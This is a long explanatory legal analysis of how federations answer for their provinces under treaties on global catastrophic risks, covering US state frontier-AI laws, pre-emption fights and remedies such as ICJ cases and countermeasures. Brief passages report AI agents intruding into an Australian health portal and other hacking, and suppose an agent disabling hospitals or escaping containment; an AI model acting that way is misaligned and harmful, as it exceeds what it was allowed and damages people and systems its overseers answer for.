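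In many countries, provinces, states and cities run the hospitals, inspect the factories and license the land use that a treaty on a global catastrophic risk would cover. The national government signs the treaty but may lack the constitutional power to order them to comply.

### Why the nation answers for its parts

Other governments can hold a country responsible for the acts of its provinces, states and cities. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, including organs of "a territorial unit of the State". If a city health department hides an outbreak, the whole country may therefore have broken its duty to notify. Under Article 3, an act can be wrongful under international law even if national law permits it.

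The other two rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 27, a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Under Article 29, a treaty covers a state's entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary international law.

These rules can be expensive for a national government. In December 2008 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador seized timber, water and power assets from AbitibiBowater, a paper company. The company brought a claim under the North American trade agreement, and in 2010 the federal government settled it for C$130 million. Prime Minister Stephen Harper said his government would look for a way to recover such costs from provinces in future.

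Canada as a whole should answer for a province's decisions, because foreign governments negotiated with Canada and have no say in provincial politics. This applies even though it may seem unfair that taxpayers in Vancouver had to pay for a decision in St John's. If a country could avoid its duties by assigning them to its provinces, every federation could easily escape its treaties.

Article 4 can also help a federation. If the conduct of provinces counts as the nation's, a government accused of failing in due diligence could point to strict provincial rules and inspections as part of its own effort.

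### How Texas put the United States in breach

In June 1993, police in Houston arrested José Medellín, an 18-year-old Mexican citizen, over the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him without delay that he could contact Mexico's consulate. They did not, and Mexico learned of his case only in 1997, when he was on death row.

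Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in January 2003 over 54 such cases, according to *Consular Notification and the Death Penalty*, a note from the American Society of International Law. The Court rejected the United States' objection that Mexico was asking it to rule on how the American criminal justice system worked. On 31 March 2004, in the *Avena* case, it found by 14 votes to 1 that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans of their rights. It left their convictions in place but required American courts to review whether the breach had harmed each defendant's case, and let the United States choose how to carry out the review.

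The United States then failed to carry out the judgment, in six stages.

1. In February 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later the United States withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue.
2. In 2006, Texas's highest criminal court refused to review Medellín's case, because he had not raised the consular point at his trial.
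3. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. But the majority held that the relevant treaties were not self-executing, meaning that American courts could not apply them until Congress passed a statute. The President could not supply the missing law alone.
4. On 16 July 2008, the International Court ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others while it considered a new request from Mexico.
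5. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to carry out *Avena* two days earlier, but Congress did not pass it. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August.
6. On 19 January 2009, the International Court found unanimously that the United States had breached the July order. It declined to order the guarantees against repetition that Mexico wanted.

Texas has since executed several more prisoners covered by the judgment.

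The Supreme Court majority in *Medellín v. Texas* accepted that Congress could have passed a statute binding Texas. Congress passed no such statute in the four years between the *Avena* judgment and the execution. The Court's reasoning therefore does not support the claim, common among commentators, that the case proves Washington cannot control the states. Soon after *Avena*, Prison Legal News' *World Court Rules Against US for Consular Notification Failures* had already called federal helplessness a "fiction".

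A state can also comply without an order. In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor, Brad Henry, commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51 Mexicans, and gave the treaty as one of his reasons. But a treaty partner cannot rely on governors being sympathetic. Legislators should pass the implementing statute before ratification, when they still have a reason to hurry and no execution is approaching.

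### What different constitutions allow

In the United States, a treaty can give Congress power it would not otherwise have. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because the subject belonged to the states. The federal government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld that law against a challenge from Missouri.

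This power has limits. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme. Congress can therefore regulate a laboratory or an AI developer directly, but it probably cannot require state inspectors to enforce the rules. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court also refused to apply the statute implementing the chemical weapons ban to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car. The majority did not revisit *Missouri v. Holland*, but some justices wanted to narrow it.

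Australia's national parliament has a similar power. In 1982 the state of Tasmania was preparing to dam the Gordon River, below its junction with the Franklin, in an area that the World Heritage Convention protected. Parliament passed a law to stop the project. The High Court upheld most of the relevant provisions in 1983, by four votes to three, and Tasmania did not build the dam. The majority held that parliament's power over "external affairs" let it carry out the treaty.

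Canada's federal government can make a treaty on any subject, but only the provinces can pass laws to carry it out on matters within their powers. In the 1930s the federal parliament passed laws on working hours, minimum wages and weekly rest to carry out international labour conventions. The judges in London who then heard Canada's final appeals struck those laws down in the *Labour Conventions* case (1937). For treaties on provincial matters, the federal government therefore has to secure provincial laws in advance or find another federal power that fits. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a national minimum price on carbon as a matter of national concern, without overruling the 1937 decision. A federal law on frontier AI might survive on the same ground, though a law about hospital reporting would be harder to defend.

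In Belgium, when a treaty covers matters that belong to the regions or language communities, their parliaments must approve it along with the federal one. In October 2016, Wallonia, a region of 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada until it won assurances on farming and investment courts. If an international court finds Belgium in breach because a region failed to meet its obligations, the federal government may temporarily act in that region's place.

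A region that has voted for a treaty is less likely to defy it later, but getting regional consent can take too long in an emergency. Belgium's governments took about six years to agree on how to divide the country's EU climate targets for 2020. A country that requires regional consent should decide before an emergency who reports an outbreak or orders a dangerous system to stop. It should also write the national government's power to act in a region's place broadly enough that it can be used before a court has found a breach.

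### Federal clauses in treaties

Federations sometimes ask for a federal clause, which adjusts a treaty's duties to fit their constitutions. The clause's wording determines who bears the risk that a province will refuse to act.

| Treaty | What it provides for federations | If a province refuses to act |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Applies to every part of a federation without exception | The nation is in breach |
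| American Convention on Human Rights | National government must promptly take suitable measures so that the units can adopt the necessary rules | The nation is in breach if it did not make a proper attempt |
| World Heritage Convention | National government informs the units of provisions within their powers and recommends adoption | The nation has done its part by recommending them |
| UN convention on sales contracts | A federation may choose which territorial units the treaty covers | The treaty does not apply in that province |
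| Council of Europe convention on AI | A federation may reserve the right to limit its obligations to fit its constitution, but the central government remains bound | The nation must have informed and encouraged the province |

The clause in the World Heritage Convention did not help Tasmania, because the national parliament had the power to legislate itself.

Supporters of federal clauses point out that federations such as Canada might otherwise stay out of a treaty. But the clauses create unequal obligations. A unitary state such as France would have to achieve the required result throughout its territory, while a federation could meet part of the same treaty by writing to its provinces. In a treaty on dangerous laboratories, such a clause could exempt the places where the laboratories are.

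Drafters can limit the harm from a federal clause by excluding a few duties from it, such as reporting accidents. They can also require each federation to publish a list of the provinces that have adopted the rules, so that other treaty parties know which provinces are not covered. Canada joined the sales convention in 1991 for most of its provinces and added the rest later. This partial coverage worked because a contract usually affects only the parties to it, but a virus can spread from a single province that has not joined.

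### Ways to get provinces to act without ordering them

When a national government cannot order states to act, it usually offers them money with conditions attached. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the US Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing federal funding for Medicaid, which covers healthcare for poor people, if the state refused to expand the programme. A condition is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if the state could realistically refuse the money.

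A model law lets provinces adopt the same text instead of each drafting its own. The United States used one to carry out a 2007 convention on collecting child support across borders. A national commission of state-appointed lawyers wrote the text, and Congress made federal child support money depend on its adoption. Every state passed it, and the United States ratified the convention in 2016. Officials could follow the same steps for a laboratory treaty by publishing a model licensing law, funding inspectors in states that adopt it, and ratifying the treaty once the states with laboratories it covers have passed the law.

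Implementation agreements suit countries where provinces want a say in the terms. Under a 1957 understanding, Germany's federal government seeks the states' consent before it makes treaties on matters within their exclusive powers. Canada negotiated separately with its provinces over the environmental and labour agreements that accompanied the North American trade treaty of 1994. Only some provinces signed, so the agreements did not fully cover the country.

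A national government can also bypass the provinces by placing a duty directly on private bodies. American states require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to state officials, but the states pass the data to the federal health agency voluntarily. The United States protected this arrangement in 2006 by attaching a federalism reservation to the rewritten International Health Regulations. During COVID-19, Congress required laboratories to send their test results to the federal government as well. This kind of duty works for catastrophic risks because national officials get the facts quickly, even while they argue with the provinces about who should respond.

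### Agreements that states and cities make themselves

Provinces, states and cities sometimes want to do more than their national government. California and Quebec each limit greenhouse gas emissions by requiring large emitters to hold permits. On 1 January 2014 they linked their permit markets, so a refinery in Los Angeles could use a permit issued in Quebec.

In October 2019, the Trump administration sued California over the agreement linking its carbon market with Quebec's. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other agreements with foreign powers. In March 2020, federal judge William Shubb rejected the claims under both provisions. He found that the agreement was unlike the alliances that the treaty ban covers, and that California had kept control of its own programme and could leave. In July he also rejected the argument that the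 market intruded on federal foreign policy, because the government had not shown a clear conflict or more than an incidental effect on foreign relations. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021.

The freedom to leave helped California win in court, but it also makes such an agreement weak. Ontario joined the carbon market in January 2018 and elected a new government that June. The new government stopped trading within weeks, although the agreement called on departing members to try to give a year's notice. California and Quebec had to block transfers from Ontario's accounts to protect their market.

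US states also have to avoid contradicting the national government's foreign policy. In 1999, California passed a law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust victims and their families. The President had been negotiating with European governments for voluntary payments instead. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with that policy, although none of the resulting agreements expressly overrode state law.

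A state that wants to deal with foreign governments is therefore less open to legal challenge if it regulates a danger in general terms, applies the same rules to companies from every country, and makes only promises it can withdraw. A California law requiring safety tests for all large models would be easier to defend than one that applied only to Chinese developers.

### Whether cities and regions meet their climate pledges

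Climate policy offers the best evidence on voluntary local commitments, and the results are mixed. *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (Hsu et al., 2020) examined more than 1,000 European cities that had promised to cut emissions by 2020 and found that about 60% were on track. *Pledges and progress* (Markolf et al., 2020) found that fewer than half of the 100 largest US cities had both a target and a starting measurement of emissions. Roughly two-thirds of the cities that could be assessed were behind on their targets.

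Cities usually measure their own emissions, and the quality of their measurements varies. *Under-reporting of greenhouse gas emissions in U.S. cities* (Gurney et al., 2021) compared 48 cities' own figures with independent estimates and found that the cities under-reported their emissions by about 18% on average. A city may also meet its target because the national electricity supply became cleaner, regardless of what its council did.

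California had more control over the outcome because it put its 2020 emissions target in a statute and gave a state agency power to enforce it. Emissions fell below the target in 2016, four years early, partly because solar power had become cheaper. Still, a treaty partner has better reason to trust a local commitment if it includes a legal duty, outside measurement and an official who can impose penalties.

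### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of that kind. They apply to a small number of companies whose models people use around the world.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

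New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, and shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

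These laws can protect people abroad because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for Australia. But Australians cannot enforce them, and their definitions exclude some incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health portal injured nobody, so the company probably did not have to report it to California on that ground.

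States can also use other laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over that summer's cybersecurity incidents. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The suit also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

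If Australia brought a claim against the United States, the federal government could cite both SB 53 and the lawsuit as American efforts to control the danger, even though the Trump administration has tried to discourage such measures.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Republican leaders failed to add a similar measure to a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

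The administration then tried other methods. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

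In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), denies that the President or the commission can override state law in this way. *Medellín* supports him, since the Supreme Court would not let even a president trying to carry out an international judgment change state law without Congress. *Garamendi* might let the administration override state law through an executive agreement with another country. But the Court said in *Medellín* that this line of cases concerned agreements to settle civil claims, and an agreement on AI safety rules would not do that.

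States may still back down before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI act. In May 2026 the state replaced the act with one based on giving notice. EPIC said the new act dropped many safety and testing requirements.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four others on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of duties. All developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending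 of at least $10 billion, must let a licensed outside body assess their work continuously. Fines reach $1 million per violation per day.

In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

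Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump could veto the bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the election could bring a federal standard.

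### The case for one national rule and the case against it

Developers train a model once and release it in every state, so fifty different reporting forms would add cost without adding much safety. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". A national regulator would also have access to classified intelligence and could hire specialists a small state could not afford.

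Opponents worry that Congress will set the rules and then neglect them. In 2025 the digital rights group EFF argued against the ten-year ban because states had responded faster to AI and needed to be free to address new problems. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint about an early version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. He told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". His group later said that the FRONTIER Act improved on the draft but needed critical changes, including a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

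States have so far acted faster than Congress, which favours the opponents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. Three states had enacted frontier safety laws by then. Leading AI companies have stayed in California since SB 53 took effect, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). This is weak evidence about the cost of regulation, because the law mainly requires disclosure and companies rarely move their headquarters within a year.

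Floor pre-emption would answer Carson's objection but make the rules less uniform. It would also need a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose that federal law gave developers 72 hours to report any loss of control, and a state gave them 24 hours but covered only incidents that injured someone. The state law would have the stricter deadline but a narrower definition of what must be reported. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the laws to be compared provision by provision and letting a developer send one report to both governments by the earlier deadline.

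### What each outcome would mean for a treaty

| Outcome in Congress | Effect on a future AI treaty | Main risk for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| No federal statute | Washington would rely on state reports and probably want a federal clause | A state weakens or repeals its law |
| Federal ceiling, as in the July bill | One office could receive reports and carry out the treaty | States could not fill gaps if Congress or the regulator did too little |
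| Federal floor | The same office would apply a national minimum, and states could exceed it | Courts take years to decide which state laws survive |
| Pre-emption without federal duties | Washington would have few domestic rules with which to carry out a treaty | Developers face weaker controls than before |

Pre-emption without federal duties would also strengthen a claim under the harm prevention rule, because the United States would have removed partly effective safeguards after the events of 2026 had shown why it needed them.

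The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. But this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If a treaty required a halt at an earlier warning sign, Congress might have to amend the statute before the United States could comply. Legislators could avoid this by authorising the Secretary now to carry out later international commitments on AI safety, within stated limits.

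The federal government can improve its warnings to other countries without new legislation from Congress. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government. The two could agree that California will forward each report on the day it arrives, and that a named federal office will decide within 24 hours whether to alert a foreign government. California could also offer information directly to foreign regulators, if either side could end the arrangement at any time. It should first ask the State Department whether the proposed exchange conflicts with any federal agreement on AI incidents, since such an agreement might require secrecy.

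## Responding to a breach

A government that believes another state has failed in its duty usually complains privately first and turns to courts or economic pressure only if that doesn't work. The early steps take few resources, but a mistake in them can cause a later case to fail.

### Protest and consultation

A claim begins with notice to the other state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the notice may specify what the other state must stop doing and what reparation the claimant wants. A state that stays silent for years can lose its claim if its silence amounts to acceptance.

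In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom could proceed, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court dismissed those three in October 2016, holding that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made its accusation clear to each government before filing. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the Court's President cast the deciding vote. A diplomatic note stating the accusation to each government would probably have removed the objection.

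Notice can also strengthen the claim. If Australia formally warned the United States that American developers were testing agents in a way that endangered Australian systems, the United States could not say after the next intrusion that it was unaware of the danger.

Some treaties provide only for talks. The ASEAN haze agreement requires parties to settle disputes by consultation or negotiation, so Singapore and Malaysia cannot use it to take Indonesia to court.

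### Which states may complain

A state can complain about a breach that injured it. It can also complain without being injured if the duty is erga omnes, meaning owed to the international community as a whole. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is erga omnes, so any state may object to a breach. Foster reports scholars' view that the Court had never before acknowledged that right so plainly.

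An uninjured state has fewer remedies than an injured one. It may demand that the other state stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim money for itself. The Gambia used a similar right under the Genocide Convention in 2019, when it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed in 2022 although The Gambia had suffered no injury.

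It is less clear whether any state could complain about a dangerous laboratory or AI model. Brunnée argues in Völkerrechtsblog that all obligations to prevent climate harm, including the duty to assess risks, count as erga omnes. But the Court based its finding on every state's interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A lawyer could extend this reasoning to a virus that might start a pandemic, because it threatens every country, but only the injured state could complain about an intrusion into one ministry's computers.

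### What treaty committees can do

Many treaties have a committee that reviews compliance. Complaining to the committee is cheaper than a lawsuit and causes less offence, but its value depends on what the committee can withhold from a state that breaks the treaty.

The Paris Agreement's committee cannot withhold anything, and the Court noted that it also cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. The Court rejected some states' argument that the climate treaties' own procedures replaced the general law of state responsibility, partly because those procedures were not designed to decide who is responsible. Governments agreed in 2015 that the Paris article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, but in the Court's view, this does not affect claims under the general law.

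The ozone treaty's procedure had more force. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and, together with an international fund, made aid depend on its progress. Russia stopped all production of CFCs at the end of 2000, after the deadline.

### Asking for an advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states whose conduct is in question. This makes an opinion attractive to small countries that cannot sue a large one. An opinion is not binding, but it can change what governments find defensible. In 2019 the Court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands, and the Indian news site ThePrint cites Britain's later negotiations to return them to Mauritius as an example of a government respecting the Court.

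States have used the 2025 opinion mainly in diplomacy. Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the opinion, drafted the General Assembly resolution that endorsed it in May 2026. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* reports that 63 states co-sponsored the resolution and that China voted for it. The American delegate objected to "so-called obligations" based on non-binding conclusions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. Saudi Arabia said that the climate treaties alone should determine what states owe.

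Vanuatu made concessions to win this support. An early draft would have set up an international register of evidence of damage and claims, but negotiators removed it to win votes, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. The resolution asks the UN Secretary-General for a report in the session that opens in September 2027. Vishal Prasad, who leads the Pacific students' group that first proposed the opinion, told the International Bar Association that this report would assess compliance. That is doubtful, because the text quoted in Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) requires the Secretary-General to write it "without implying any determination of responsibility", so claimants probably can't rely on it to identify states in breach.

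In November 2026, Vanuatu said that the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion must guide the COP31 climate talks (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026). Bauer, Makomere and Mbeva, in *A tool for turbulent times?* (2026), call the opinion legally clear but politically contested, and recommend using it as a tool of climate diplomacy rather than a substitute for diplomacy.

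### The need for consent to a lawsuit

Payne (2025), in *Unpacking the ICJ's Recent Opinion on Climate Change*, expects the opinion to create new opportunities for cases between states. The main obstacle is that the Court can hear a case only if both sides have consented. A state can consent in three ways:

- by a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, often with exceptions;
- by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court;
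- by a special agreement to submit a particular dispute.

Fewer than half of UN members have made a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 1972, China withdrew the declaration it had inherited. In October 1985, the United States gave notice that it was ending its own, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting armed rebels. A state that accuses either country of breaking the harm prevention rule therefore has no general right to take it to the Court, even if the evidence is overwhelming. China and the United States are the world's two largest emitters of greenhouse gases and are home to nearly all the leading AI developers.

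The fact that a duty is owed to all states (erga omnes) does not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it. In the *East Timor* case (1995), the Court said that the erga omnes character of a duty and the need for consent are "two different things". It refused to rule on Portugal's claim against Australia because it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

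A treaty clause sometimes lets one state bring a case against another. China has joined the UN law of the sea convention, which allows compulsory proceedings over most marine pollution. Since greenhouse gases count as marine pollution, an island state could try to bring a climate claim against China under the convention. The United States never joined, so it can't be sued this way. Even a successful claim might not change much. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that China had damaged coral reefs in the South China Sea in breach of the convention. China had refused to take part, and it still rejects the ruling.

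Special agreements work when both governments want a ruling. Indonesia and Malaysia jointly submitted a dispute over two islands in 1998, and Malaysia and Singapore did the same over another island in 2003. Indonesia has much less reason to agree to a case about haze, in which it could only be the defendant.

No police force enforces binding judgments. The Security Council may enforce one, but in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on the US to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. A country can also fail to comply while accepting that it must, as the United States did when Texas defied the *Avena* judgment.

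### Proving a breach and proving a loss

A claimant needs to prove damage only when asking for compensation, and must then also show that the breach caused it.

In the climate proceedings, the Court applied its ordinary test for causation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It rejected some governments' argument that causation was impossible to establish because emissions mix in the atmosphere, and others' argument that it should be presumed. For climate damage, the test involves two questions. The first is whether climate change caused the event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which depends on the facts of each claim.

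The Court also said that an injured state may sue any one responsible state without suing the others. A court can divide responsibility for the damage among several states.

Suppose that a cyclone causes $1 billion of damage in an island state.

1. Scientists attribute 20% of the damage to climate change, or $200 million.
2. The respondent produced 5% of the emissions responsible, which accounts for $10 million.
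3. The wrongful act is the failure to regulate, not the emissions themselves. If proper regulation would have prevented half of the respondent's emissions, its share is $5 million.

No court has adopted this method, and both sides would dispute every percentage. The third step would probably cause the most trouble, because a court would have to estimate what a careful government would have done decades ago.

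A laboratory accident has a single source, but it can still be hard to prove that a state's breach caused the harm. In the Srebrenica case, the Court awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not be certain enough that Serbia would have prevented it by doing its duty. A government that never assessed the risks a laboratory posed to other countries has plainly breached a duty, but the victims' state would still have to show that an assessment would have led to changes that prevented the virus from escaping.

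Uncertainty about the amount is easier to overcome. In exceptional cases, a court may award a single overall sum within the range the evidence supports. The dispute over whether the 2015 haze killed 19 people or about 100,000 would therefore not necessarily defeat a claim.

### What claimants have received

Canada's claim over the debris of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 relied partly on a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

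In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018), the International Court of Justice awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland and felled nearly 300 trees. The Court awarded about US$379,000, including roughly US$123,000 for environmental damage and restoration. Most of the rest covered Costa Rica's expenses, such as monitoring flights and a dyke.

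| Claim | Sought | Awarded or paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954, settled in 1981 | C$6 million | C$3 million | 50% |
| Environmental damage from the 1990–91 Gulf War, decided by 2005 | About US$85 billion | About US$5.3 billion | 6% |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, 2018 | US$6.7 million | US$379,000 | 6% |
| *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, 2022, over an armed conflict | More than US$11 billion | US$325 million | Under 3% |

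Four claims are too few to prove a pattern, and claimants often ask for more than they expect. But absolute liability made Canada's case simpler, and Canada recovered the highest share of its claim, so drafters of a treaty on dangerous laboratories or AI should consider it. The Gulf War claims succeeded on a larger scale because the Security Council had set up a commission to decide them and paid the awards out of Iraq's oil revenue. A state with a veto could block the Council from doing the same to it.

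### When no one could pay

The law of reparation aims to put victims in the position they would have been in without the breach. That aim makes little sense for a global catastrophe. If each life is valued at $7 million, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the deaths of 5 billion people would be a loss of $35,000 trillion, roughly 300 times the world's annual output. The responsible state could not pay this, and there might be no court left to order payment.

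The limit on what anyone can pay also weakens deterrence. Suppose the owner of the high-risk laboratory could pay no more than $1 billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year, the owner's expected liability would be $100,000 a year. The expected 2,000 deaths a year would represent a loss of $14 billion at the same value per life. An owner who considered only the possible lawsuit would spend far too little on safety. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer might inspect the laboratory, but no insurer could cover the whole loss either.

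For the largest dangers, a claimant should focus on stopping the breach. The Court said in 2025 that the duty to stop may require a state to revoke laws and administrative measures, which could include the licence for a dangerous activity. A breach does not cancel the original duty, so a state cannot pay damages and continue the breach.

A case at the Court usually takes years, but the claimant can ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders to protect its rights until judgment. To get them, it must show an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop construction of the pulp mills in Uruguay, and the Court refused because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. A government trying to stop an AI training run would face the same difficulty if experts disagreed about the danger. Evidence from an earlier escape or a failed containment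 test would help much more than a general estimate of the risk.

States sometimes ignore interim orders from the International Court of Justice. In June 1973, in cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the Court told France to avoid nuclear tests that spread fallout over their territory. France tested again within weeks, but after further protests it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the Court held that France's public statements legally bound it, and closed both cases. The lawsuits and the diplomatic damage from the tests probably contributed to France's decision to stop.

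### Countermeasures

A state that cannot bring its case to court may apply pressure itself. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling a visit or ending voluntary aid. In a countermeasure, the injured state does something that would normally be illegal. It suspends one of its obligations towards the state in breach, for instance by withholding a payment it owes under a treaty.

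The International Law Commission's 2001 articles allow countermeasures only to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they must end once the other state complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

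Proportionality limits how a state may respond to a breach. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory in 1992. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken its treaty obligations but that the diversion was a disproportionate response.

The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures over a breach of an erga omnes duty. Since 2022, the European Union, the United States and others have frozen about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves over its invasion of Ukraine, although most of these governments were not direct victims of the invasion. This practice supports a right to act collectively. Such a right would matter greatly to small states, since a countermeasure by Samoa alone would put little pressure on the United States or China. But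 powerful governments could abuse it by acting against weaker ones on thin evidence.

Suppose an AI agent running on servers abroad is disabling a country's hospitals. The country could disable those servers as a countermeasure only if the state that hosts them had breached a duty of its own. Otherwise the country would have to plead necessity, which excuses a breach only if it was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Neither argument would justify bombing the data centre.

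### National courts as enforcers

National courts avoid the problem of consent, and their orders are harder for governments to ignore. But these courts mostly enforce duties to people at home, so people abroad tend to benefit only indirectly.

In the *Urgenda* case, a Dutch environmental group won a court order in 2015 requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019 on the basis of Dutch residents' human rights. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), the government made little effort to carry out the order, and the pandemic and low gas prices helped it comply. Still, because the order set a numerical target, the claimants and anyone else could check whether the government had met it.

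Germany's constitutional court went further towards people abroad in *Neubauer* (2021). It found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because the law allowed generous emissions until 2030 and did not adequately plan the cuts needed afterwards, so young Germans would later have to accept drastic limits on their freedom. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

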